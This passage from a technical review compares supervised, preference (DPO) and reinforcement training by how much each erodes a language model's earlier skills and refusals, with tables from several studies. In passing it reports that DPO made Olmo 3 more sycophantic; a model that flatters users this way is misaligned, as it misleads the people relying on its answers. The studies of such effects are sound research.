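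An SFT term also trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. If another model wrote them, this reintroduces off-policy imitation, which can itself cause forgetting. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made their Olmo 3 Think model worse, although the same responses were useful as the chosen half of preference pairs. Adding an SFT term when training on those pairs would make the model imitate the same responses that had made it worse.

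Two papers propose more fundamental repairs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to the missing normalisation of the implied reward, which leaves unseen responses unaccounted for, and adds a regulariser to correct it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty in the original objective with other measures of distance and derives a condition they must meet to resist displacement. A loss that met the condition reduced displacement in experiments and was competitive with DPO on standard tests, but the paper proves only that the condition is necessary, not sufficient. All these changes still act through the training pairs, so they can keep a chosen refusal likely but cannot preserve a model's ability in Welsh if no pair is in Welsh.

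### From the first experiments to current recipes

The original experiments used models with at most 6 billion weights and three tasks: writing positive film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and answering single questions in a dialogue. In the film-review task, DPO achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than PPO, the standard RL algorithm of the time, even when PPO had access to the true reward. In summarisation, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. Every test used the trained task or a similar one, such as summarising news articles, so the experiments did not test whether the models had lost earlier capabilities.

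By Lambert's account, developers took until the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work. It then spread, letting small teams tune models on preferences without running RL. Its purpose has since changed. Ettinger and colleagues, who built Olmo 3 at the end of 2025, use it mainly to improve reasoning. Their method, delta learning, relies on the gap in quality between two responses rather than the quality of either one. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B writes the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The model can learn from the contrast even when imitating the better response no longer improves it. In the Instruct version of Olmo 3, the same recipe produced the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues measured.

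The scores of the 32-billion-weight Think model after each stage show gains and losses side by side:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| AlpacaEval (chat quality) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
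| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |

Reasoning, programming and chat improved with DPO, but scores fell on both tests of exact instruction following. The 3.3-point fall on IFEval is several times the standard deviation of about 0.9 that Ettinger and colleagues measured between repeated runs. The 7-billion-weight model also scored lower on IFEval, and its score on the MATH benchmark fell from 94.4 to 92.4. RL then raised these scores above their pre-DPO levels, partly because it trained on instructions with checkable constraints. RL also improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it directly followed SFT. Ettinger and colleagues had to tune the amount of preference data, because training for too long hurt performance.

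Other developers use DPO as one of several components. Lambert lists SmolLM3, which was trained with DPO on reasoning traces in 2025, and Liquid AI's LFM2, which was trained with length-normalised DPO on partly fresh responses before a final RL stage. Nvidia combined DPO with a second preference loss in a single stage of Nemotron 3's training. Instella-MoE's training still included a DPO stage in 2026.

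Ettinger and colleagues say that developers of reasoning models tend to skip preference tuning because it is known for matching human values, not for adding capability. Lambert's explanation is that DPO is limited by what its fixed dataset covers, while the largest laboratories have the resources for online methods that reach higher peak performance. He thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that it is most useful when the training data comes from many different teacher models. He offers these as hypotheses, and the leading laboratories publish too little about their training recipes for others to test them.

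Commercial access to DPO is shrinking too. According to OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* page, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer accepts new users. The whole platform is closing, including supervised fine-tuning, so the closure is not evidence that DPO in particular failed.

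## Choosing the method for a later stage: what supervised, preference and reinforcement training each cost

A team that wants to change a finished model can often choose among collecting worked answers and training the model to imitate them with SFT, collecting comparisons and using DPO, or writing a checker and using RL. Two methods can teach a similar skill but do very different amounts of damage to the model's earlier capabilities, so this choice comes before any decision about replay.

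### SFT and DPO on the same models

Thede and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of SFT and DPO. They further trained seven chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal data and, separately, on medical data. For each subject, they produced one version of each model with SFT, one with DPO and one with SFT followed by DPO. The SFT mixture had 60,000 examples and the DPO mixture had 126,000 pairs. Half of the SFT examples and 60% of the pairs were general material, so the losses below occurred despite a large amount of replay.

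Their CapTrack suite draws on 28 existing benchmarks for its three groups: ability (CAN), default behaviour (WILL) and execution (HOW). Ability includes coping with rephrased questions and other languages, and execution includes calling tools, remembering earlier turns and citing the right source. Every result is a change relative to the starting model:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{\text{old score}}$$

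Thede and colleagues acknowledge that measuring losses as percentages of the starting score makes the same loss in points look worse in a weaker model. A fall from 80 to 76 counts as −5%, and a fall from 40 to 36 as −10%. Fourteen of the 52 measures use a language model as judge, but results varied by only about 1.1 percentage points between judges.

In the main runs, Thede and colleagues set the learning rate for SFT at five times the rate for DPO so that both methods would reach similar skill in the new subject. DPO's gentler settings alone could have explained why it did less damage. They therefore repeated the comparison with the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size for both methods. SFT lost 12.66% on average and DPO lost 2.71%, slightly more than the 2.43% it lost in the main runs.

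The paper gives the formula for plain DPO, but the runs probably also included an SFT loss on the chosen response. The DPO settings list an "RPO α" of 0.2, which in common training software is the weight of that extra term.

The averages also hide large differences between abilities and model families. These are some of the results for legal training:

| Ability | After SFT | After DPO alone |
|---|---|---|
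| Knowledge and basic skills | −4.3% (Llama), −11.3% (Gemma) | Largely preserved |
| Reasoning | −8.2% (Llama) | −1.2% (Llama) |
| Work in other languages | Down to −29.4% (Llama) | About −9% |
| Length of answers | −39.3% (Gemma), −35.8% (Llama), −3.4% (Qwen) | −6.7% at worst |
| Tool use | −7.2% (Llama) | −5.3% (Qwen) |

Much of the damage from SFT was to the models' writing habits. Llama and Gemma models wrote less and used over 40% less formatting, such as bullet points and tables. These changes are expected, because SFT trains a model to imitate the length and layout of its training answers as well as their content. Including them in the average overstates the damage for readers who care mainly about knowledge and reasoning.

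One of the largest falls is hard to interpret. After SFT, Gemma's score for responding to incomplete requests dropped by 54.9% and Llama's by 17.5%. Thede and colleagues built this test by cutting the last 100 tokens, including the question, from prompts that contain a long text. The score counts how often the model attempts a response instead of refusing, so it may fall because the model sensibly declines to answer a missing question.

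Other losses are more clearly harmful. Llama's score for keeping track of a conversation over several turns fell by 16.6% and Gemma's by 10.2%. Citation scores fell by 4.6% to 8.2% in all three families, mainly because the models cited the wrong sources.

### What DPO damages and what it restores

DPO's average loss is low, but it includes two losses that could matter a great deal to a company with users in ten countries or one that relies on the model's own refusals. Multilingual performance fell by about 9%, a drop that affected Llama and Qwen models but largely not Gemma. Scores for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1% for Llama and 1.1% for Qwen.

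When DPO followed SFT, it reversed some of the earlier damage. Llama's instruction-following score was 13.5% below the starting model's after SFT and 1.7% below it after DPO. Its score for covering the important points of an answer rose from 14.1% below the starting model's to 4.8% above it. Mathematics scores partly recovered, programming scores recovered less consistently, and multi-turn conversation scores remained below the starting model's.

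A short run of preference training is unlikely to have rebuilt skills that SFT had erased. The recovery fits Zheng and colleagues' experiments, where models kept a skill but stopped using it. Thede and colleagues caution that a higher score may reflect padding or rigid answer patterns. Coverage scores are especially vulnerable because a longer answer has more chances to include the expected points.

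They also tried GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an RL method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. They trained three models with 8 to 14 billion weights on about 41,000 legal examples, using a learned reward model. The average loss was about 4%, close to DPO's, but it again hid larger losses in one area, this time in the Llama model's instruction following and output format.

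### What the models learned in return

Low forgetting is worth little if the model has learned little. The paper includes results from four tests in the new subjects, and the medians across the seven models show a different strength for each method:

| Test | DPO | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning), change | +3.2% | +1.2% | +1.4% |
| HealthAdvice (classifying medical advice), change | +3.1% | +3.6% | +6.1% |
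| PubMed Causal (classifying cause and correlation), change | +4.0% | +34.2% | +26.3% |
| AskDocs (answering patients), wins against the starting model | 79.2% | 30.4% | 84.5% |

On LegalBench, models trained with DPO learned more and forgot less than those trained with SFT. On PubMed Causal, DPO barely improved the typical model's score, while SFT raised every model's score. The medical SFT data included exercises in detecting causes, whereas the DPO pairs compared answers to patients' questions, which AskDocs also tests. DPO therefore can't replace SFT when the task a model has to learn appears only in the worked answers.

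To try to reduce the damage, Thede and colleagues also replaced the legal data with samples from Tülu 3, a public collection of general training data, and kept everything else the same. The models handled rephrased questions better but did slightly worse at mathematics and reasoning. They also refused even fewer unsafe requests, although the new data was harmless.

Merging the new weights with the old ones, or training a smaller LoRA, reduced forgetting but also reduced legal skill. Several merging formulas produced the same trade-off on Llama 3.1 8B, and lowering the LoRA's learning rate had much the same effect as lowering its rank.

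### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Two groups independently found a much larger gap between SFT and RL, and both attribute it to where the training answers come from. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each run trained a model on one task, which was either following exact instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU, a multiple-choice test) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to make another number. They measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on the other two tasks, MATH and two safety tests.

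For SFT, a much larger Llama model wrote the answers. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers with 1 and incorrect ones with 0. The results for their two larger models, in percentage points, were:

| Target and method | Llama 3.1 8B: gain | Llama 3.1 8B: loss elsewhere | Qwen 2.5 7B: gain | Qwen 2.5 7B: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| IFEval, RL | 18.4 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
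| MMLU, SFT | 11.1 | 38.5 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| MMLU, RL | 14.6 | −0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Countdown, SFT | 25.5 | 36.4 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Countdown, RL | 60.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means performance improved slightly. In a separate chat test, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training, 0% after SFT on Countdown, and 42.0% after RL on the same task.

SFT caused much more forgetting here than in CapTrack, partly because the training was narrower and more aggressive. The two larger models trained for two passes at five times the SFT learning rate that Thede and colleagues used, and the smaller models at a hundred times that rate. In a separate test, a lower rate reduced forgetting, but SFT then did not reach the same skill on the target task, even with more passes.

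RL differs from SFT in three ways that might explain why it causes less forgetting. It trains on answers the model generates during training, it usually has a KL penalty, and it weights each answer by how well it scored. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty and found similar forgetting in every case except Llama models trained on IFEval. They then replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method that doesn't compare each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO, but in most cases they forgot about as little. This left training on the model's own newly generated answers as the main explanation.

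Generating new answers at every training step is slow, so it matters how often they need to be refreshed. Sampling correct answers once from the starting model and running SFT on them did not prevent forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B, trained this way on MMLU, lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained on answers from the larger model. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data worked far better. In tests on two Qwen models, it matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task with little or no forgetting.

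The proposed mechanism involves the direction of the KL divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT draws its samples from the target distribution, while RL draws them from the model. In a simplified picture, the model's probability distribution has two peaks, one for its old abilities and one for its first attempts at the new task. SFT must place probability wherever the target answers lie, and it can take some of that from the old peak. RL works on answers the model already gives, so it can move the second peak towards the target without changing the first.

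Chen and colleagues simulated this with simple bell curves. When both methods had gained 0.9 of the possible overlap with the new target, SFT had lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old one and RL had lost almost none. But when the starting distribution had only one peak, RL lost slightly more than SFT (0.70 against 0.64). RL also began to forget when the new target was far from the model's first attempts. The argument therefore depends on the model already having some ability at the new task, which RL also needs to work at all.

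### KL divergence as a warning sign

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a more general rule. They argue that forgetting depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence on prompts from the new task:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_0(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

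Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one. To estimate *D*, a team saves some of the starting model's answers to new-task prompts, with their log-probabilities, then scores the same answers with the new checkpoint and averages the drop in log-probability. An answer that goes from −40 to −43 contributes 3 to the average. The estimate needs no data from older tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach, which is fairer than comparing single runs. RL improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on six benchmarks of earlier skills, whereas models trained with SFT lost some of those skills in reaching the same level.

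They tested the rule on a small image classifier, where they could run hundreds of experiments. The task was to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by answering with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. Suppose the starting network gives each of these a probability of 20%. SFT on data that labels every even digit "0" might raise that answer to 96% and leave 1% for each of the others. The network is no more accurate than before, but *D* is now about 2.1. RL rewards all five answers equally, so nothing in the reward favours that change.

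In the classifier, a curve based on *D* explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods and settings. The size of the weight change explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how Shenfeld and colleagues measured it. They also calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and when they ran SFT on those labels, the network forgot even less than with RL. SFT is therefore not harmful if its targets are close to what the model would already have produced.

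The rule is weaker in language models, where the curve explained 71% of the variation. Chen and colleagues measured the same quantity in their smaller models and found that its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. After SFT on answers from the larger model, Llama 3.2 1B had a KL divergence of 61 on IFEval and 1,255 on Countdown, yet its scores on other tasks fell by similar amounts, 26.2 and 24.2 points. A rising *D* is a reason to test a checkpoint early, but there is no fixed value above which a run becomes damaging.

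### What this predicts for DPO

Neither group tested DPO. If their explanation is right and forgetting depends mainly on where the answers come from, DPO on pairs written by other models should cause about as much forgetting as SFT. Pairs generated by the starting model are on-policy at first but become less so as training changes the model, like the answers that Chen and colleagues sampled only once. Sampling new pairs from the model during training should prevent the most forgetting.

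The nearest test supports the prediction. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen on science questions with SimPO, a preference loss without a reference model, using correct and incorrect answers from outside sources. Its trade-off between learning and forgetting resembled SFT's. A version of RL that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. The protection against forgetting therefore came from sampling from the model rather than from training on incorrect answers.

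Thede and colleagues' result suggests otherwise. Their pairs came from fixed datasets, yet DPO caused only about a fifth as much forgetting as SFT. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement, since Shenfeld and colleagues trained SimPO at 50 to 450 times the rate used for DPO in the main CapTrack runs. The two experiments also differ in the reference model and probably in the SFT term.

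The form of the DPO gradient suggests another reason. SFT raises the probability of everything in an answer, including its language, length and layout. DPO updates the model along *g_c* − *g_r*, the difference between the gradients for the two responses, so whatever the responses share largely cancels. If both are in English and about 200 words long, DPO does little to change the model's language or length. But it trains at full strength on any difference that recurs across many pairs, even if nobody intended it. That would explain why, in Blank and colleagues' study, DPO made Olmo 3 more sycophantic than SFT on the same chosen responses did.

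Measuring *D* can also show drift that the DPO loss does not. When the reference model wrote both responses in a pair, the average fall in their log-probabilities is an estimate of *D*. In the earlier example, the chosen response went from −40 to −42 and the rejected one from −50 to −58, an average fall of 5. If they had gone to −37 and −53 instead, the average fall would be zero, but the DPO loss would still be 0.44. For such on-policy pairs, likelihood displacement is therefore a form of the drift that Shenfeld and colleagues link to forgetting. A team should estimate *D* on pairs kept out of training, because training directly changes the log-probabilities of the pairs it uses.

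### Forgetting in released models

Laboratory comparisons of SFT and RL may exaggerate the gap that users of real models would see. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 30 combinations of model and training, most of them public releases. It compared each model with the checkpoint it was trained from on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks covering nearly 100 subjects.

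They followed individual questions instead of averages. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right both before and after training, but ten right answers have become wrong and ten wrong ones right. Its accuracy is unchanged, yet it has lost 10% of the items. To remove the effect of lucky guesses, Harmon and colleagues subtract the flips they would expect by chance. With *F* for the share of questions that went from right to wrong, *k* for the number of options and *a* for accuracy before and after,

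$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{\text{after}}),\; 0\right)$$

With four options, the correction in this example is 1.3 points, which leaves 8.7%. This assumes that guessing before training is unrelated to guessing afterwards. If the model guessed at the same questions both times, luck alone would turn about five answers in 100 from right to wrong, so the correction is probably too small. The models also answered with some randomness, so a few answers would have changed between two runs of the same checkpoint.

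Even so, most of the forgetting was low to moderate. Instruction tuning caused some losses in knowledge and culture and clear gains in mathematics. Training a chat model on a small set of reasoning examples caused little forgetting or improvement. Large reasoning datasets gave mixed results, with consistently high forgetting in models trained narrowly on code. Some of that forgetting was a failure to follow the answer format, since these models gave a number where the test required a letter or put the answer inside Python code. The culture category, which had some of the worst losses, has only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

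Harmon and colleagues did not separate SFT from RL in their reasoning results because the two looked similar. This seems to contradict Chen and Shenfeld, but the released models differ in their data, starting points and amounts of training, which could easily hide a difference between methods. The RL models also differed greatly from one another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO, forgot a lot and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Intellect-2 forgot very little but also barely improved at mathematics. RL in a real project can go wrong or achieve little, and the method alone does not determine how much a model will forget.

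The studies also disagree about whether larger models forget less, so a team can't count on size to protect earlier capabilities. Harmon and colleagues generally found less forgetting in larger models, Thede and colleagues found no consistent trend, and Shenfeld and colleagues found the same SFT trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

### The order of SFT and DPO

Developers usually run SFT before DPO, so the second stage can undo part of the first. Fernando, Shen and colleagues examined this in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024). Harmon and colleagues report that Fernando's team found that running the stages in sequence balanced the two goals poorly and lowered MMLU scores by about 2%. Fernando's team proposed optimising both losses together and proved that their method converges.

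A model with a single weight *w* shows the problem. Let the SFT loss be (*w* − 1)² and the preference loss *w*². SFT moves the weight to 1. Preference training, if it runs to the end, then moves it to 0 because the SFT loss no longer has any influence. At 0, the two losses add up to 1. Training on both together would settle at *w* = 0.5, where they add up to 0.5. Stopping preference training halfway would reach the same point here, but in a model with billions of weights, the path the weights take during that stage may never pass through the best compromise.

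Later results show that the loss does not always occur. In the CapTrack experiments, adding DPO after SFT raised the LegalBench score of four models, left one unchanged and lowered two by less than 0.2 percentage points. Scores on PubMed Causal were less stable: Llama 3.1 8B was 17% above the starting model after SFT but 49% below it after DPO. The experiments compared sequences of stages and included no jointly trained model, so they do not show whether joint training would have prevented such drops.

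DPO is more likely to preserve the skills that SFT taught if the preference pairs exercise them. If the pairs don't, adding an SFT loss on some of the first stage's examples, a simple form of replay, brings the training closer to what Fernando and colleagues recommend.

### Losing safety behaviour through harmless training

Refusals need separate attention because training on harmless material can weaken them. The standard early reference is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). More recent models have the same weakness. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, and a Mistral model to behave safely, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

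The runs used learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁵ and one or two training passes, with and without LoRA. Safety scores fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew, though less in the larger models. Helpfulness also fell, and had nearly collapsed by a divergence of about 0.3 per token. A run that stays close to the starting model therefore loses less safety and helpfulness, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' rule.

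Sabbaghi and colleagues' remedy is to change the earlier safety training so that its results survive whatever comes later. Ordinary RL maximises the average reward *r*. Their method, FRPO, maximises the worst average reward among all models within a certain KL divergence, which leads to the objective

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

plus the usual KL penalty. A small λ gives bad answers more influence. Compare a model whose answers all earn 0.5 with one whose answers earn 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Their average rewards are equal, but with λ = 0.5 the first scores 0.50 and the second about 0.28. The method favours the consistent model because a small later change cannot turn its good answers into bad ones so easily.

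FRPO preserved safety better than the alternatives under both SFT and RL. It also helped preserve mathematical skill. After further training on code, models that had learned mathematics with FRPO were 22% more accurate on MATH than those trained with GRPO. However, only a team that controls the earlier stage can use FRPO. Someone who downloads a finished model has to protect its refusals during the new stage.

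DPO does not solve this problem. It reduced refusals of unsafe requests in the CapTrack experiments, and Razin and colleagues saw refusals fall sharply even when the preference pairs were meant to strengthen them. RL looks safer in Chen and colleagues' results, where averages that included two safety tests hardly changed. But an average can hide a fall on one test, and a reward for correct mathematics doesn't measure refusals.

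### Making the choice

RL's advantage over SFT is better supported than DPO's. Chen and colleagues at Princeton and Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found it independently in controlled experiments, although with models of at most 14 billion weights. The strongest evidence that DPO does little harm to earlier capabilities comes from one group, led from Thomson Reuters, a company that adapts models for legal work. Harmon and colleagues did not test DPO by itself, and they share an institution, the Tübingen AI Center, with that group.

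Independent work on preference training is less reassuring. SimPO caused forgetting similar to SFT's, DPO increased sycophancy in Olmo 3, and refusals fell sharply in Razin and colleagues' models. These results don't overturn the matched comparison, which covered far more abilities. Low forgetting is still a likely result of a cautious DPO run with well-matched pairs, but the loss function doesn't guarantee it, so a team should test for forgetting.

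The choice of method depends first on the new skill. RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the task and a way to score its attempts. DPO needs pairs of responses that differ in the behaviour to be learned. SFT can teach behaviour that the model never produces, which is the best reason to use it despite the greater loss of earlier capabilities.

| What the new stage has to do | Method to try first | What to test most carefully |
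|---|---|---|
| Teach a task or format that the model never gets right | SFT at the lowest learning rate that still teaches it | Other languages, answer length, multi-turn conversation, older skills in general |
| Improve work that a program can check | RL, if the computing budget allows | Instruction following, output format, whether the model has improved at all |
| The same, with less computing power | SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled again for each pass | Older skills, and KL divergence after each pass |
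| Improve judgement, tone or quality that people can only compare | DPO with a low learning rate, on pairs that differ mainly in the intended way | Refusals, other languages, sycophancy, log-probability of chosen responses |
| Teach a new subject and improve the answers in it | SFT, then DPO on pairs that use the new skill | Whether DPO has removed what SFT taught, compared with a jointly trained version |
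| Adapt a model whose refusals matter | Whichever method fits the task, with refusal examples in the data | Refusal of unsafe requests and acceptance of harmless ones, at every checkpoint |

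## Training one preference objective after another

Teams often collect preference data in stages. A team may use DPO to make a model harmless and months later collect comparisons that would make it more helpful. Training the existing checkpoint on the new pairs takes less compute than starting again with both sets. *Thomson*, for example, describes one DPO stage for broad alignment, then a second that starts from the resulting checkpoint and specialises the model in research tasks. The later training may weaken a preference that the model learned through earlier DPO.

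### Four datasets, each in both orders

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, tested how well a model retains such preferences through later training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one objective and then on another, using a LoRA of rank 32 and β = 0.3, and repeated each experiment in the reverse order. Each stage used its starting checkpoint as the reference model.

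The datasets differ in how compatible their two objectives are. HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, has separate collections for helpfulness and harmlessness, which share less than 1% of their prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two objectives, but many of its harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, which gives a much stronger signal. Bhandari and colleagues took ratings of verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2. They took instruction following and honesty from UltraFeedback, and these two objectives tend to favour the same answers.

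After each stage, they scored held-out pairs for both objectives, using the original Llama model as the baseline. Accuracy in the table is the share of pairs for which the chosen response has become more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the original model. The original model therefore scores 50% by definition. The arrows show the change during the second stage.

| Dataset and order | Old objective: reward margin | Old objective: accuracy | New objective: accuracy |
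|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0 → 61.4 | 38.1 → 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1 → 55.4 | 41.1 → 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1 → 80.1 | 51.2 → 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0 → 57.0 | 45.3 → 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6 → 95.9 | 51.4 → 58.7 |
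| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3 → 57.4 | 73.5 → 95.4 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following, then honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1 → 87.8 | 84.3 → 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instruction following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4 → 84.1 | 85.8 → 87.9 |

On HH-RLHF, training on the second preference weakened the first in both orders. Harmlessness training removed 68.8% of the helpfulness margin, shrinking the helpful response's average log-probability gain over the unhelpful one from about 2.4 to 0.8. Helpfulness training removed 23.6% of the harmlessness margin. Neither preference disappeared, since accuracy on both stayed above 50%.

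Those percentages overstate the effect of training order. The model trained on harmlessness first finished with 61.4% accuracy on harmlessness and 57.8% on helpfulness. The model trained on helpfulness first finished with 59.7% and 55.4%. With one random seed and 1,000 test pairs per objective, gaps of that size could be due to chance.

On UltraFeedback, both objectives improved whichever was trained first. But training on instruction following alone had already raised honesty to 84.3%, so the honesty stage was close to training the same preference again. The UltraFeedback runs also took 875 steps per stage, compared with about 281 on HH-RLHF and fewer than 70 on HelpSteer2, so the differences between datasets may partly reflect the amount of training.

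### When margin and accuracy disagree

When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by almost ten points. This is possible because a few large changes can dominate the average margin, while accuracy depends only on how many pairs have a positive margin. Suppose seven of ten pairs have a margin of 1.2 and three have −0.7. The average is 0.63 and the accuracy is 70%. If later training moves two pairs to 8, four to 0.5 and four to −1.5, the average rises to 1.2 and the accuracy falls to 60%.

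Harmlessness training on this dataset produces very large margins, so it could easily have had such an effect on the few helpfulness pairs that also differ in safety. Bhandari and colleagues consider the fall in accuracy better evidence that helpfulness suffered.

They also followed each pair separately, using a length-normalised margin that involves no reference model:

$$m = \frac{\log \pi(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_r \mid x)}{|y_r|}$$

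By this measure, 51.3% of the PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness pairs improved during harmlessness training, which is almost no change. For the same checkpoint, one of the other two measures showed a rise and the other showed a fall.

Even on UltraFeedback, where both objectives improved on average, about one in five pairs from the earlier objective lost margin. On HH-RLHF, only 39.3% of helpfulness pairs improved during harmlessness training. The quarter that the model had ranked most confidently lost an average of 0.093 in margin per token, while the least confident quarter did not change. Some of this difference is expected, because pairs selected for unusually high margins have more margin to lose. That cannot fully explain it, though, since the most confident quarter gained the most on UltraFeedback.

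### Whether the objectives pull against each other

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether opposed gradients caused the losses. At five to eight points in each second stage, they measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the old and new objectives. A cosine of −1 means direct opposition, and 0 means no relation. The averages ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, including in the runs where the old preference weakened.

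These values make strong opposition between individual batches unlikely, at least in the LoRA weights, the only ones measured. The objectives as a whole could still conflict, because a gradient computed from a small batch is largely noise specific to that batch's preference pairs. If the objective itself contributed only a tenth of each gradient's length, a true cosine of −0.7 would be measured as −0.007.

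Bhandari and colleagues also found that the weight changes in the second stage were almost exactly perpendicular to the LoRA left by the previous stage. This is weak evidence, because half of a LoRA's matrices start with random values. With the usual starting values, a rank-32 LoRA on this model has a norm, or overall length, of about 48.9 before any training, and the trained LoRAs had norms of 48.8 to 49.4. The second-stage changes were therefore compared mostly with random numbers, and almost any update would be perpendicular to those.

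The paper suggests less direct causes, such as general drift or the absence of old data from the second stage. If the absence of old data is the cause, mixing old pairs into the second stage should help, but the experiments included no such run.

### Which model to use as the reference

For the second stage, a team can measure change from the previous checkpoint or from the original model. The choice determines what the DPO objective treats as a departure. Let π₀ be the original model, *r*₁ the reward behind the old preference and *r*₂ the reward behind the new one. An ideal first stage produces a model π₁ proportional to π₀ *e*^(*r*₁/β). If π₁ then serves as the reference, the ideal result of the second stage is

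$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\, e^{r_2/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{(r_1 + r_2)/\beta}$$

If π₀ serves as the reference, it is

$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{r_2/\beta}$$

and the old reward has vanished, even if training starts from π₁.

The choice of reference model also affects the gradient. Suppose harmlessness training moved a helpfulness pair 10 units of log-probability in the wrong direction, and β = 0.1. If the reference is the previous checkpoint, the pair starts the helpfulness stage with a margin of 0 and a gradient weight of 0.5. If the reference is the original model, the pair starts with a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.73, so training pushes harder to undo the harmlessness stage.

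The previous checkpoint is better for keeping the old preference, but it guarantees much less than the formula implies. The formula assumes an exact optimum on every prompt, while DPO constrains the model only on the pairs in the current data. Bhandari and colleagues used the previous checkpoint and still lost most of the helpfulness margin.

A moving reference also allows small drifts to add up. Suppose each of three datasets slightly favours longer answers, by a reward difference of 1 with β = 1, and the original model gives a long and a short answer equal probability. If each stage uses the previous checkpoint as the reference, the ideal probability of the long answer rises to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, because each stage penalises only the change from the checkpoint before it. If every stage uses the original model as the reference, the ideal probability stays at 73%.

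In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated cycles of DPO with the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When each cycle started from the previous checkpoint and used it as the reference, the trait often grew, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the trait mostly did not grow. Because the starting point and the reference changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the growth came from the reference.

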